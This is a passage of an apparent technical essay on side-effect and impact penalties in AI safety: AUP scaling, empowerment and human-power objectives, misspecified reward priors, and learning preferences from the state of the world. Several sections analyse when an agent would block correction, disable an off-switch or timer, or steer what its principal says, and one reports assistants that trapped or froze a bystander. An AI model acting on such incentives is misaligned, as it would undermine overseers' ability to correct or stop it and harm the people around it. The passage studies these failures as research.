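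This limits what anyone can infer from a side-effect penalty. If designers had records of what people ask robots to do, they could check whether one request in ten involves flowers, but the records would not contain the figure of 50. The revised version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper on relative reachability calls the number attached to each goal "a weighting or normalizing factor" and suggests larger weights for states that people value more, whereas their future-task paper treats the corresponding number, $F(i)$, as the probability of a future task. Equal values of $F$ could therefore mean that all requests are equally likely, but they also fit a household in which somebody asks for a cup a hundred times as often as for the fire extinguisher and getting the extinguisher matters a hundred times as much.

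### What SCALE does and does not fix

Turner and colleagues introduced SCALE because the size of the auxiliary Q-values is arbitrary. If the designers multiply all the auxiliary rewards by 10, the penalty and SCALE both become ten times as large, so their ratio stays the same. SCALE fully corrects only this kind of change of units, where all the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by the same number.

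Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward, however, changes the penalty. If episodes never end, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward does not change the best policy for any of them or the differences between Q-values. But with $\gamma = 0.996$, it adds $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ to every no-op value. Rewards between 0 and 1 originally have no-op values of at most 250, so SCALE at least doubles and the penalty falls to half or less. Turner and colleagues prove that the constant has no effect if SCALE is a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action, but in their experiments they used the sum of the no-op values.

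SCALE also cannot correct the units of a single auxiliary reward. In the first vase robot example, driving into the vase changed 56% of what the robot could achieve. Raising the reward for the shelf job from 1 to 10 makes that figure 92%. Raising the reward for the charging point to 10 instead makes it 19%, and with the default weight the robot goes back to driving through the vase. The best way to do each job is the same in all three cases.

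The task reward has its own units. If the designers multiply it by 50, they also have to multiply $\lambda$ by 50 to keep the agent's behaviour the same. Several later versions of AUP leave out SCALE. Overman and Bayati explain that they do not need it because they tune $\lambda$ anyway. Tuning can replace a correction that applies to the whole penalty.

Designers could divide each change in ability by the no-op value for the same reward, so that the units of individual rewards would no longer matter. The penalty for losing all of one ability would then equal the penalty for losing all of any other. This is also a choice about how to weight abilities, and it would give the fire extinguisher no more weight than the cup.

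A single weight also cannot correct the proportions within a penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. Some reactions produce a little toxic waste, and others produce more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. The system chooses the reaction with less waste, even if most of it is toxic. With a high $\lambda$ the plant stands idle, and with a low one it may release toxic waste. To get the harmless reaction, the designers would have to specify how much worse a kilogram of toxic waste is than a kilogram of oxygen.

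## Whose abilities count, and who controls the correction

The derivation also makes assumptions about people that changing the reward prior or weight cannot remove. In the delayed specification game, the person only announces the true reward. The agent does all the fetching, cleaning and repairing, so what the person can get after the announcement is whatever the agent can achieve. The agent also cannot hasten or prevent the announcement. But real people use their homes and workplaces themselves, and an agent that shares those places may be able to stop them from correcting it.

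### The agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered measuring impact by what humanity can attain. He decided against this because it would be "pretty complicated", and because the agent behaved better when the penalty used its own attainable utilities as a proxy. Rohin Shah replied that penalising changes in what people can attain would be a bad idea anyway, since the AI would never help anyone do anything. He added that if the agent's abilities are a good proxy for people's, penalising changes in the agent's abilities should be bad for people in the same way.

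Turner answered that actions people dislike get a larger penalty than those they welcome, because people are more likely to switch off an agent that does something they dislike, and an agent that is off can attain nothing. Shah thought this helped only up to a point. If an asteroid were about to wipe us out, the agent would know we wanted it to stop the asteroid but still couldn't do so.

Shah's objection applies to the absolute value. If the agent's reward included the signed change in people's abilities, the agent would gain by helping people. But the derivation supports a bonus for the *agent's* abilities, which can increase when people's do not.

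Suppose a robot has just finished using a workshop's only drill. It can do any later drilling job in two steps if it keeps the drill, or in four if it hangs the drill on the shared rack. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its attainable value for a drilling job is 0.81 if it keeps the drill and 0.66 if it returns it, so an agent that maximises average attainable value keeps the drill. A person who wants to drill a hole can do it in two steps if the drill is on the rack, but not at all if the robot has it.

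In the game, this person would lose nothing, because the robot would hear about the hole and drill it. But suppose the robot gets a fraction $q$ of the drilling jobs, and people do the rest themselves without telling it. Keeping the drill is then worth $0.81q$, while putting it back is worth $0.66q + 0.81(1-q)$. Putting it back is better unless the robot gets more than about 84% of the jobs. AUP does not solve this problem either, since it penalises returning the drill, as it penalises putting back the master key.

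### Putting other people's values into the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own attainable values with those of whoever acts next. The agent has a set of possible value functions $V$, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

on top of its task reward, which has its own weight $\alpha_1$. The value functions can belong to several people, or they can be guesses about one person. They reflect what those people can do and how they actually behave, so they need not be the best possible values. If we ignore discounting, the basic future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is the special case in which every value function belongs to the agent itself.

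This is again an average of values over a prior, and the agent gains by raising it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version for agents that act at the same time, in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents must each make a box in a factory that has only one key, and then leave. Each agent loses 1 per step, and the second loses a further 100 if it never gets the key. The second agent follows fixed rules, and the first learns its own behaviour with $\alpha_1 = 1$.

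| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile if the second agent's reward has more than 1/90 the weight of the first's. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the second agent's reward has more weight than the first's.

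The choice of deviation function matters here too. In another example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first of them decides where to leave it. If it uses the plain average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it caps each value at its level in the starting state, so that only losses count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others. This last agent receives no penalty for helping people but gains nothing by it, which is a milder form of the problem Shah described.

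Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to obtain a realistic distribution over other people's values. They point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, which brings back the problem of loudness. The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it may try never to finish if it expects that term to be negative.

### Empowering people without asking what they want

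Other methods try to do without a distribution over people's values. *AvE* (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's control over the environment without inferring the person's goal. The usual measure of this control is empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world. It is how many bits someone who saw only the later state would learn about the action. A person choosing evenly among four doors to four different rooms has two bits of empowerment, and none if a robot has blocked three of the doors.

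The definition of empowerment contains no reward prior, but the theorems that connect it with reward need one. In symbols, the guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's empowerment, $\mathcal{J}$ is their average reward over the prior, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. If the prior does not treat all states alike, the proof needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. This correction does much the same job as mean reward in the delayed specification game. Without it, an assistant has no reason to prefer a choice of four comfortable rooms to a choice of four flooded ones.

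The same paper warns that empowerment can conflict with what a person has decided to do. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for their holidays, but nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having one. In the delayed specification game, unused options lose their value once the person announces the true reward. An assistant that maximises empowerment never receives such an announcement, so it keeps valuing options the person has chosen to give up.

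*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the bound to agents built on language models. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves a related bound for an agent that chooses among its skills once it has a reward. It uses a prior that partly solves the problem of how finely to describe the world. The prior draws each state's reward from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b(s)$ is the state's reference probability. If designers split a state into two equal halves, each half has half the reference probability and twice the variance, so the spread of possible returns stays the same for a policy that spends equal time in both. Describing a broken vase as 1,000 arrangements of shards therefore does not in itself make broken vases more important, but the designers still have to choose $b$.

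High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. If an assistant always brings coffee to people who want tea and tea to people who want coffee, the drink reveals exactly what each person wanted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, noting that when the goals are someone else's, their labels carry commitments that the assistant is meant to serve.

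*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. When a programmer types predictable code, their actions carry little information about the future. The assistant therefore learns to write code only as far as a language model can predict it, and leaves the next real decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method does not infer what a particular programmer wants, but it relies on a very informative prior because the language model was trained on what other people have written.

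### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals they can reach. In the later version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define the power of person $h$ as

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where each goal $g$ is a set of states, and $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person reaches it from $s$, given how they are likely to behave. If $\zeta$ were 1, the sum would be the number of goals times the average of $C_g$ under a uniform prior. It would be the future-task reward with a person in place of the agent, and the logarithm would not change which states rank highest.

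Heitzig and Potham derive from a set of axioms that the exponent $\zeta$ must be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes scores $1 + 1 = 2$, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$. A plain average rates the two choices as equal, because if every possible goal is equally likely, the person achieves theirs equally often in both cases. The preference for certain outcomes therefore comes from the axioms, not from uncertainty about the person's goal.

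It also affects how many options the agent offers. People sometimes choose the wrong item from a menu, more often when the menu is long. In the model, the best length is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ again measures how reliably the person chooses. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the agent offers six options. With $\zeta = 1$, a longer menu would always score higher despite the mistakes.

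In a small gridworld from the 2025 paper, a locked door separates a person from the square they want to reach. The robot has no information about that goal and optimizes only for the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a later version could replace the sum over goals with an expected value under a prior that the agent updates as it learns about people. That would bring the method much closer to the derivation.

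### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that serves one person can make life harder for others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped the user pursue it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

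| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

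Another version of the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the original assistant had weakened the bystander, this version strengthened the bystander in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result.

Heitzig and Potham want more protection than a sum provides. They combine the power of different people as

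$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, if two people each have a choice between two options, taking away one person's choice is never acceptable, however many options the other gains. With $\xi = 2$, the same is true even if three others gain. Maximizing the sum of people's expected rewards would allow such a trade if the gain were large enough. The formula therefore includes a judgment about fairness that cannot come from a prior over what each person wants.

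The delayed specification game has one principal, so bystanders matter only as much as the principal cares about them. If the reward prior leaves them out, the agent has no reason to keep their options open.

### When the agent can block the correction

Turner and colleagues warn that maximising POWER may be a bad idea for an agent that shares its environment with people. The agent may prevent people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can't easily reach it. Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that neither can happen.

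We can drop this assumption with a short calculation. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the agent learns the true reward on arriving in state $s$, and let $W(s)$ be the most it can expect from arriving there without having learned it. Then

$$W(s) = p(s)\,V_{\mathcal{D}}(s) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\Big[\bar{R}(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[W(s')\big]\Big].$$

Suppose the agent can permanently block the correction, with no other effect. All later values of $p$ are then zero, and the agent can get at most $V_{\bar{R}}(s)$, the attainable value of the mean reward. If it leaves the correction possible, it can follow the best policy for the mean reward while it waits, and it collects the same rewards until the correction comes. At that point it can expect $V_{\mathcal{D}}$, which is never less than $V_{\bar{R}}$. So $W(s) \geq V_{\bar{R}}(s)$, and the agent gains nothing by blocking the correction.

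If the vase is worth 50 or −50 with probability 0.1 each and the correction rate is 0.01, a robot that can still be corrected takes the detour and expects 2.5 units. A robot that has blocked the correction takes the shortcut and gets 1. Even without a penalty on gains in ability, then, a robot would block the correction only if doing so brought more than 1.5 units in some other way, and it would give up about 2 units to raise the correction rate to 0.1, for example by finding the principal and asking.

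However, the robot has this incentive only if it takes into account how its actions affect the correction. The reward function in Theorem 2.9 has a fixed $p$, so a robot trained on it could disconnect its own receiver and still collect $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$ at every step for keeping the vase intact, even though no correction could arrive. If disconnecting the receiver also protected it from being switched off, its attainable values would rise, and so would its reward. Turner and colleagues describe this danger. Avoiding it requires the bonus for average attainable value to disappear when the agent makes correction impossible.

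The agent also has to treat the correction as evidence about something it cannot change. Suppose the robot can talk the principal into asking for flowers, whatever the principal really wants. If the true reward is what the principal wanted all along, the request contains no information, and using the vase is worth nothing on average. If the true reward is whatever the principal ends up saying, persuasion is worth 50 units every time. A robot that reasons the second way will try to control what the principal says, even though it will not block the correction.

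### Shutdown that carries no information

An off-switch can also work as a correction. Suppose the robot is about to use the vase, and the principal will switch it off only if the vase is an heirloom. The robot then gains 50 units in one case out of ten and never loses any, so its expected gain is 5. If the switch were disabled, the robot would use the vase even when it is an heirloom, and its expected gain would be 0. More generally, if a plan is worth $U$ and the principal stops it exactly when $U$ is negative, the robot's expected gain is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least as much as it could get by deciding for itself. AI safety researchers call this kind of model the off-switch game.

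The argument fails if the shutdown is unrelated to what the robot is doing. If a timer cuts the power one time in ten, the robot learns nothing from it and loses, on average, a tenth of the value of any good plan. A robot that maximises expected reward will disable the timer if doing so loses less reward than the shutdowns would.

It can also fail if the robot is more reliable than the principal. Suppose the robot thinks that using the vase is worth 50 with probability 0.19, −50 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. Without the switch, using the vase has an expected value of 9. A switch controlled by a principal who never makes mistakes raises this to 9.5. If the principal makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, the value is $9.5 - 10\varepsilon$, which is below 9 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 5%. This threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong when the vase matters,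 so it falls as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is certain of its reward gains nothing from the switch, and even a tiny chance of a mistaken shutdown gives it a reason to disable the switch.

The agent that Heitzig and Potham describe never learns from being switched off, because it does not try to find out what people want. They prove in a simple model that it will usually disable a button that would destroy it, since people would then lose its help permanently. It usually leaves a pause button working, because pausing the agent is one more option for people. But it may disable the pause button too if it expects people to press it too often, or if they depend heavily on its help.

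AUP's penalty for avoiding shutdown applies whether a careful principal or a timer controls the switch. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a strict enough limit on impact makes the agent leave its off-switch alone, however much it expects to gain by staying on. Uncertainty about what people want cannot produce this behaviour in an agent that is certain of its reward, so designers who want it in such an agent have to require it separately.

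## What happens when the assumed prior is wrong

Nobody believes that people's wishes follow the distributions behind AUP's random rewards or the future-task reward, so an agent using either penalty will work for someone whose wishes come from a different one. How much the penalty protects that person depends on how far apart the two distributions are and on how the penalty treats gains.

### A bound on the loss

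Suppose the designers compute a penalty with an assumed distribution $q$ over reward functions, while the true reward comes from a distribution $p$. Let $c$ be a number large enough that no reward function is more than $c$ times as likely under $p$ as under $q$. Write $d(R)$ for the attainable value that an action costs under reward function $R$, which is negative if the action brings a gain. Then

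$$\mathbb{E}_p[d] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_p[\max(d,0)] \;\leq\; c\,\mathbb{E}_q[\max(d,0)] \;\leq\; c\,\mathbb{E}_q|d|.$$

Counting gains as zero can only raise the average. Replacing $p$ with $c$ times $q$ can only raise it further, because no negative terms remain. Counting the gains as losses can raise it again. So the true expected loss of attainable value is at most $c$ times either a decreases-only penalty or an absolute one. The designers don't need to know $p$ to use these bounds, only how far it could be from $q$.

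The signed average has no such bound, because gains on some rewards can cancel out a loss on the true one. Suppose a robot moves a tool trolley to another floor, and the designers assume that four later jobs are equally likely. The move lowers attainable value by 0.8 on the first job and 0.2 on the second, and raises it by 0.4 on the third and 0.6 on the fourth. The signed average is 0, the decreases-only penalty is 0.25 and the absolute penalty is 0.5. If the person is certain to want the first job, the real loss is 0.8, but the signed average stays at 0 however much it is scaled up.

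| $c$ | Largest possible expected loss | $c$ × signed average | $c$ × decreases only | $c$ × absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The largest possible loss is the average loss over the worst $1/c$ of the assumed rewards. At $c = 2$, for example, the real distribution can put all its probability on the two jobs that the move makes harder. Designers who distrust their prior could use this average as the penalty. Unlike the plain derivation, it would give them a reason not to let gains fully offset losses. It would still give them no reason to treat gains as harm, and neither would planning for the least favourable true reward.

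The signed average does have a weaker guarantee. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. The true expected loss can exceed the signed average by at most this distance times the range of $d$. In the trolley example, the distance between "all four equally likely" and "certainly the first" is 0.75 and the range is 1.4, so the bound is 1.05.

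*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for agents that start with a wrong prior and learn as they go. The main case is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent makes $H$ choices, the wrong prior lowers its expected total reward by at most $2H^2$ times the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the right one. With ten choices and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10.

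In the delayed specification game, a wrong prior can lead an agent to cause permanent damage before the announcement fully corrects its beliefs. Over a very long series of choices, however, the prior hardly matters as long as it gives the truth some probability, because the evidence eventually outweighs it.

### How large the ratio can get

AUP uses only a finite sample of auxiliary rewards, not a whole distribution. If we treat the sample as the prior, any reward outside it has probability zero, so no value of $c$ works and the bound does not apply.

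We can still use the sample to estimate how common losses are. If an action lowers attainable value for none of 30 random rewards, we can be 95% confident that it lowers it for less than about 10% of the rewards in the underlying distribution. With five rewards, the bound is 45%. These bounds hold only if the action was chosen before the rewards were drawn. An agent that searches for a plan with a low penalty will tend to find plans that cause losses for rewards outside the sample.

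The future-task reward can cover every state, but it has a similar gap because it gives no probability to wishes that combine states. The robot got the same bonus for either of the two landings, even though a person who wanted both rooms inspected lost 0.81 if the robot chose the wrong landing.

Suppose instead that the designers could use the uniform distribution, with an independent reward between 0 and 1 for each of $N$ states. This distribution is continuous, so it gives the person's exact reward function probability zero, and we have to allow a margin. If two reward functions differ by at most 0.05 in every state, the attainable values per step also differ by at most 0.05. A random reward function is this close to the true one in all $N$ states with probability $0.1^N$, as long as no true reward is within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The bound then holds with $c = 10^N$, which is ten billion for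 ten states, and an extra loss of up to 0.1 per step.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose a robot can settle in any of ten states with a whole vase or ten with a broken one, and can't mend the vase. The person gives every whole-vase state a random reward above ½ and every broken-vase state a random reward below ½. Only one draw in $2^{20}$ from the uniform prior fits this pattern, so $c$ is about a million. Under the uniform prior, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.043 per step. Multiplying this by $c$ gives a bound of about 45,000, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1. The person actually loses 0.5, about 12 times the penalty. With 1,000 states of each kind, the loss is still 0.5, but that is about 1,000 times the penalty. The ratio of loss to penalty grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while $c$ grows exponentially.

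It takes 20 yes-or-no facts, or 20 bits, to say which of the 20 states are better than average. Each bit that the designers build into the prior halves $c$, and so lowers $\log_2 c$ by one. In their work on proxies and catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues also measure specification in bits. They show that a proxy reward cannot contain more bits about the true reward than the designer's message did, whether that message was program code or labelled choices. In the vase example, though, one short rule supplies all 20 bits, as long as the agent describes the world in terms of vases.

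Agreement on most states is a poor substitute for a small $c$. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people consider no state perfect, a value function that is wrong about a single state can lead a powerful optimiser to the worst outcome. Their theorem concerns an agent's goal, but an auxiliary reward can fail in a related way. If it matches the true reward everywhere except in the person's favourite state, it may show almost no loss when the agent makes that state unreachable.

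### The test on held-out rewards

Turner and colleagues tried to measure this protection directly in their 2022 paper. They compared an AUP agent with a plain agent, which followed the best policy for the task reward alone, in *Options* (the crate and the corner) and *Damage* (the pacing person). Ten steps in, the researchers imagined telling each agent the true reward $R$, and scored it by

$$\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^{10}\,V_R(s_{10}),$$

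averaged over any chance in the environment. This is the value of a policy in the delayed specification game when the correction always comes at step 10.

The researchers used three kinds of true reward, none of which the agents had seen. The first was a set of 1,000 random reward functions, with each state's reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second was the intended reward, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. The third was the exact inverse of the intended reward, so it rewards the side effect and penalises being at the goal.

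| AUP agent's score minus plain agent's score | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards on which AUP led, out of 1,000 | 780 | 493 |
| Mean over random rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median over random rewards | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Inverse of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

At the discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250. The mean lead on random rewards is therefore about 6% of the maximum in *Options* and 0.5% in *Damage*, where AUP led about half the time. Both distributions have long right tails, so AUP occasionally wins by a lot. Turner and colleagues could not explain why the results for *Damage* were different.

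AUP may have done little better than the plain agent in *Damage* because, under the uniform prior, an injury hardly reduces the random rewards the agent can obtain. Once a crate is stuck in a corner, the agent can change little except its own position. After a collision, it can still bring about every arrangement of the grid, but with an injured person in it. If, as a guess, the crate cuts the number of states in which the agent could settle from 100 to 15, and the collision cuts it from 200 to 100, the earlier formula for the best of $n$ random rewards gives losses of about 13 and 1.2, close to the mean leads in the table.

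The leads of 472 and 495 are less impressive than they look. A penalty of 2 at every step forever comes to 500, so the plain agent's score evidently includes that endless penalty for its side effect. Turner and colleagues call the result unsurprising because they designed AUP to pass these tests.

The inverse reward is more informative. When the AUP agent learns that the person wants the side effect, it has not yet caused it but still can, so it loses only what it missed in the first ten steps. If the designer may have the sign wrong, so that the true reward is either the intended one or its inverse, AUP has the higher expected score in *Options* unless the inverse is more than 236 times as likely as the intended one. In *Damage*, the inverse would have to be about 25 times as likely. These results are good evidence that an agent that keeps both options open does not need to know which one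 people will want.

These results are much weaker evidence for the paper's general conjecture that existing side-effect methods are "reasonably insensitive" to the reward prior. The 1,000 random rewards came from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards, so they tested the agent on new draws from its own prior, not on a different one. The other two rewards concerned the side effect that each gridworld was built around. The researchers also did not compare AUP with an agent that solved the game for each prior, which would have shown how much worse AUP performed because its prior was wrong.

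The conjecture is plausible for damage that affects most goals, because attainable values for different rewards are often correlated. It looks doubtful for damage that matters to people but does not affect most random goals.

### The dispute over value-free penalties

If the prior matters, somebody has to put information about people into it, and many researchers hoped a side-effect penalty would avoid the need for that. In the discussion of Turner's 2018 post, Rohin Shah listed three things one would want from such a penalty. It should be objective (independent of human values) and safe (preventing every catastrophic plan), and it should leave the agent able to do useful work. He doubted that any penalty could have all three properties.

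A penalty can easily meet any two of the three requirements of being objective, being safe and letting the agent do useful work. If every action carries a penalty larger than any possible reward, the penalty is objective and safe, but the agent does nothing. Having no penalty is objective and lets the agent work, but it isn't safe. Shah suspected that AUP, too, would fail on some useful task, such as designing a robot to care for elderly people. He thought AUP would either rule the task out or allow a catastrophe for some goal and plan.

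Turner replied that Shah had not shown this. He wrote that a claim about every possible penalty needs a very strong argument, and that people easily mistake not seeing how to do something for its being impossible. He had worked on AUP alone for two months and saw no reason to treat its first version as the best one. Shah agreed that he had no proof and made a weaker claim instead, that anyone who proposes a value-free penalty should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

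The density bound makes Shah's doubt more precise, though it doesn't prove it. A penalty that uses no information about people has to start from a very broad prior, for which $c$ is huge. To guarantee safety through the bound, the designers would have to multiply the penalty by $c$, and then the penalty for almost any action would exceed the reward it could bring. But the bound is often far too pessimistic, as with the vase, so a better guarantee might need a much smaller factor.

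Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, gave the best-known example in this dispute. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water is in its way. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the damage takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, the damage can't be undone.

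The physical event is the same in all three cases. Armstrong concludes that no measure of reversibility or low impact can distinguish them without some information about human preferences.

Turner objected that the robot could walk around the bucket. He argued that kicking it changes the robot's ability to pursue most goals a little, while leaving it alone carries no risk. He also said he had designed AUP to stop agents from taking power away from people, not to work out what people would count as a small effect. Armstrong replied in an addition to the post that, for nearly every action, some utility function would count the result as a huge and permanent loss, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. He argued that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that only people's preferences determine when.

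Michael Cohen, another participant, pointed out that a value-free penalty could get some of these cases right. For most goals that need the salt mixture, the loss is roughly the cost of making it again, so AUP should penalise spilling an expensive mixture more than a cheap one, without any information about people. This works for the industrial water, which is useful for many purposes, but not for the bathwater, which matters to one person and is useful for almost nothing. If one auxiliary reward in a thousand depended on having exactly that water, and spilling it reduced that reward by 1 unit, the average penalty would be 0.001. The widow would lose the whole unit, so for her $c$ is 1,000.

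Krakovna noted in the same discussion that a penalty designed without information about the true reward may be the same for a more valuable bucket as for a less valuable one. She suggested that the overall weight of the penalty could reflect how much the bucket's contents matter compared with the task, so that it would be low for a robot running to put out a fire at the far end of the pool. Weights on the separate auxiliary goals could reflect how much the contents matter in themselves. She saw no need for a penalty to be value-free, as long as it requires less information about people than learning their values in full.

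Armstrong replied that, in that case, they fully agreed. He thinks low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a small effect. On AXRP, Krakovna expressed doubts about value-free penalties similar to Shah's. She was not certain that learning a penalty would be easier than learning values in general, but she thought keeping the penalty separate might help because people could inspect the part of the reward function meant to keep the agent's impact low.

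### Evidence in the state of the world

A robot's surroundings can provide such information without any extra effort from people. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that a robot usually starts work in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a fragile vase has stood for months in a room that someone walks through every day, that person has probably been taking care not to break it.

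Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the owner, Alice, cares about the vase or doesn't. Each day she has a 30% chance of breaking it if she doesn't care and a 1% chance if she does. After ten days the vase is still whole. The probability of that is $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$ if she doesn't care and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ if she does, so by Bayes' rule the robot should now be 97% sure that she cares. If she does care, the ratio $c$ has fallen from 2 to about 1.03.

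The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for whole reward functions. It assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, with weights $\theta$. It also assumes that Alice usually chooses good actions for her reward and sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of finding the world in state $s_0$ is then a sum over everything she might have done in the previous $T$ steps:

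$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm searches for the weights that make $s_0$ most probable, allowing for a Gaussian prior on the weights, and adds the resulting reward to the task reward. Shah and colleagues compared it with relative reachability, a simple penalty for any change in the features, and the task reward alone. In the table, "partly" means the agent succeeded only with a small penalty weight.

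| Environment | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train that the robot could break | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples to collect, with no task reward | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Train needs a battery, task reward includes the train | pass | partly | partly | pass |
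| Train needs a battery, task reward omits the train | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The inferred reward can favour change as well as discourage it. In the apple environment, two apples lie in a basket that was empty earlier, so the robot infers that Alice wants apples picked. In the battery environments, one of two batteries is gone and the toy train is running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to keep running. It puts in the last battery when the train needs it. Relative reachability counts using up that battery as a loss of options, whatever Alice wants.

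In the far-away vase example, Alice would never have gone near the vase, so finding it whole was no evidence of whether she valued it, and the robot broke it. Oddly, the robot avoided breaking the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then considered every possible starting point, including some from which her shortest path led through the vase.

The assumed length of the past matters too. If the robot assumes that Alice has been acting for much longer than she has, it still learns what not to do, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that Alice doesn't want apples much.

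The same reasoning might protect the bathwater. If someone has always stepped around a bucket for a year, they probably want to keep it, but they may just have forgotten one that stands in a corner where nobody goes.

Some preferences leave no such trace. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need in the air but did not put there. Their method also requires hand-written features and a full model of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces these with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state.

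*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as one of many kinds of human choice that an agent can learn from, alongside rewards and punishments. On this view, people chose the state they left behind from all the states they could have left, so an untrodden carpet is evidence that they chose not to walk on it.

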